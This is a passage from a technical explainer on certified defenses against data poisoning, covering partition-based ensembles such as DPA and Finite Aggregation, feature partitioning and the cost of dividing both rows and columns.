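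The columns of a table have no natural arrangement, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found no way of dividing them that was consistently better than a random division. They also tried giving each group of features to several models, as Finite Aggregation does with training instances. On the Weather dataset, this made the results depend less on the particular random division, but the gains in certified accuracy were small. They suggest that the method helps less with features because a dataset has far fewer features than instances, which limits how finely a defender can divide them.

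### Dividing rows and columns together

A defender who wants to cover both inserted instances and changed columns could start from the extension that divides both rows and columns among the models. Suppose the defender assigns each row to a model by a permanent identifier, such as a customer number. Inserting, deleting or rewriting a row then affects one model, and so does changing a column. An attacker who changes *a* rows and *b* columns affects at most *a* + *b* models, so the prediction is safe if *a* + *b* is no larger than the usual certificate. This also covers changes to the same columns in the test input.

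The difficulty is that each model gets little data. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each would train on about 20 pixels from each of 1,000 images. DPA models trained on 1,000 complete images were only 56 percent accurate on average.

Recent work has not removed this difficulty. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea listed DPA, Finite Aggregation, Run-Off Election and FPA as the deterministic partition defenses, and each protects against changed rows or changed columns, but not both. The closest later work is by Gosch and colleagues, who divide a graph's labels and edges but not its node features. Their method also had too little data on small graphs, where self-training raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percent when there was no attack but left almost no predictions with a certificate.

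For flipped labels, a defender might need fewer parts if they used the analysis of individual models from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. But that analysis assumes unchanged features, so in a combined defense it could apply only to models whose columns the attacker had not changed.
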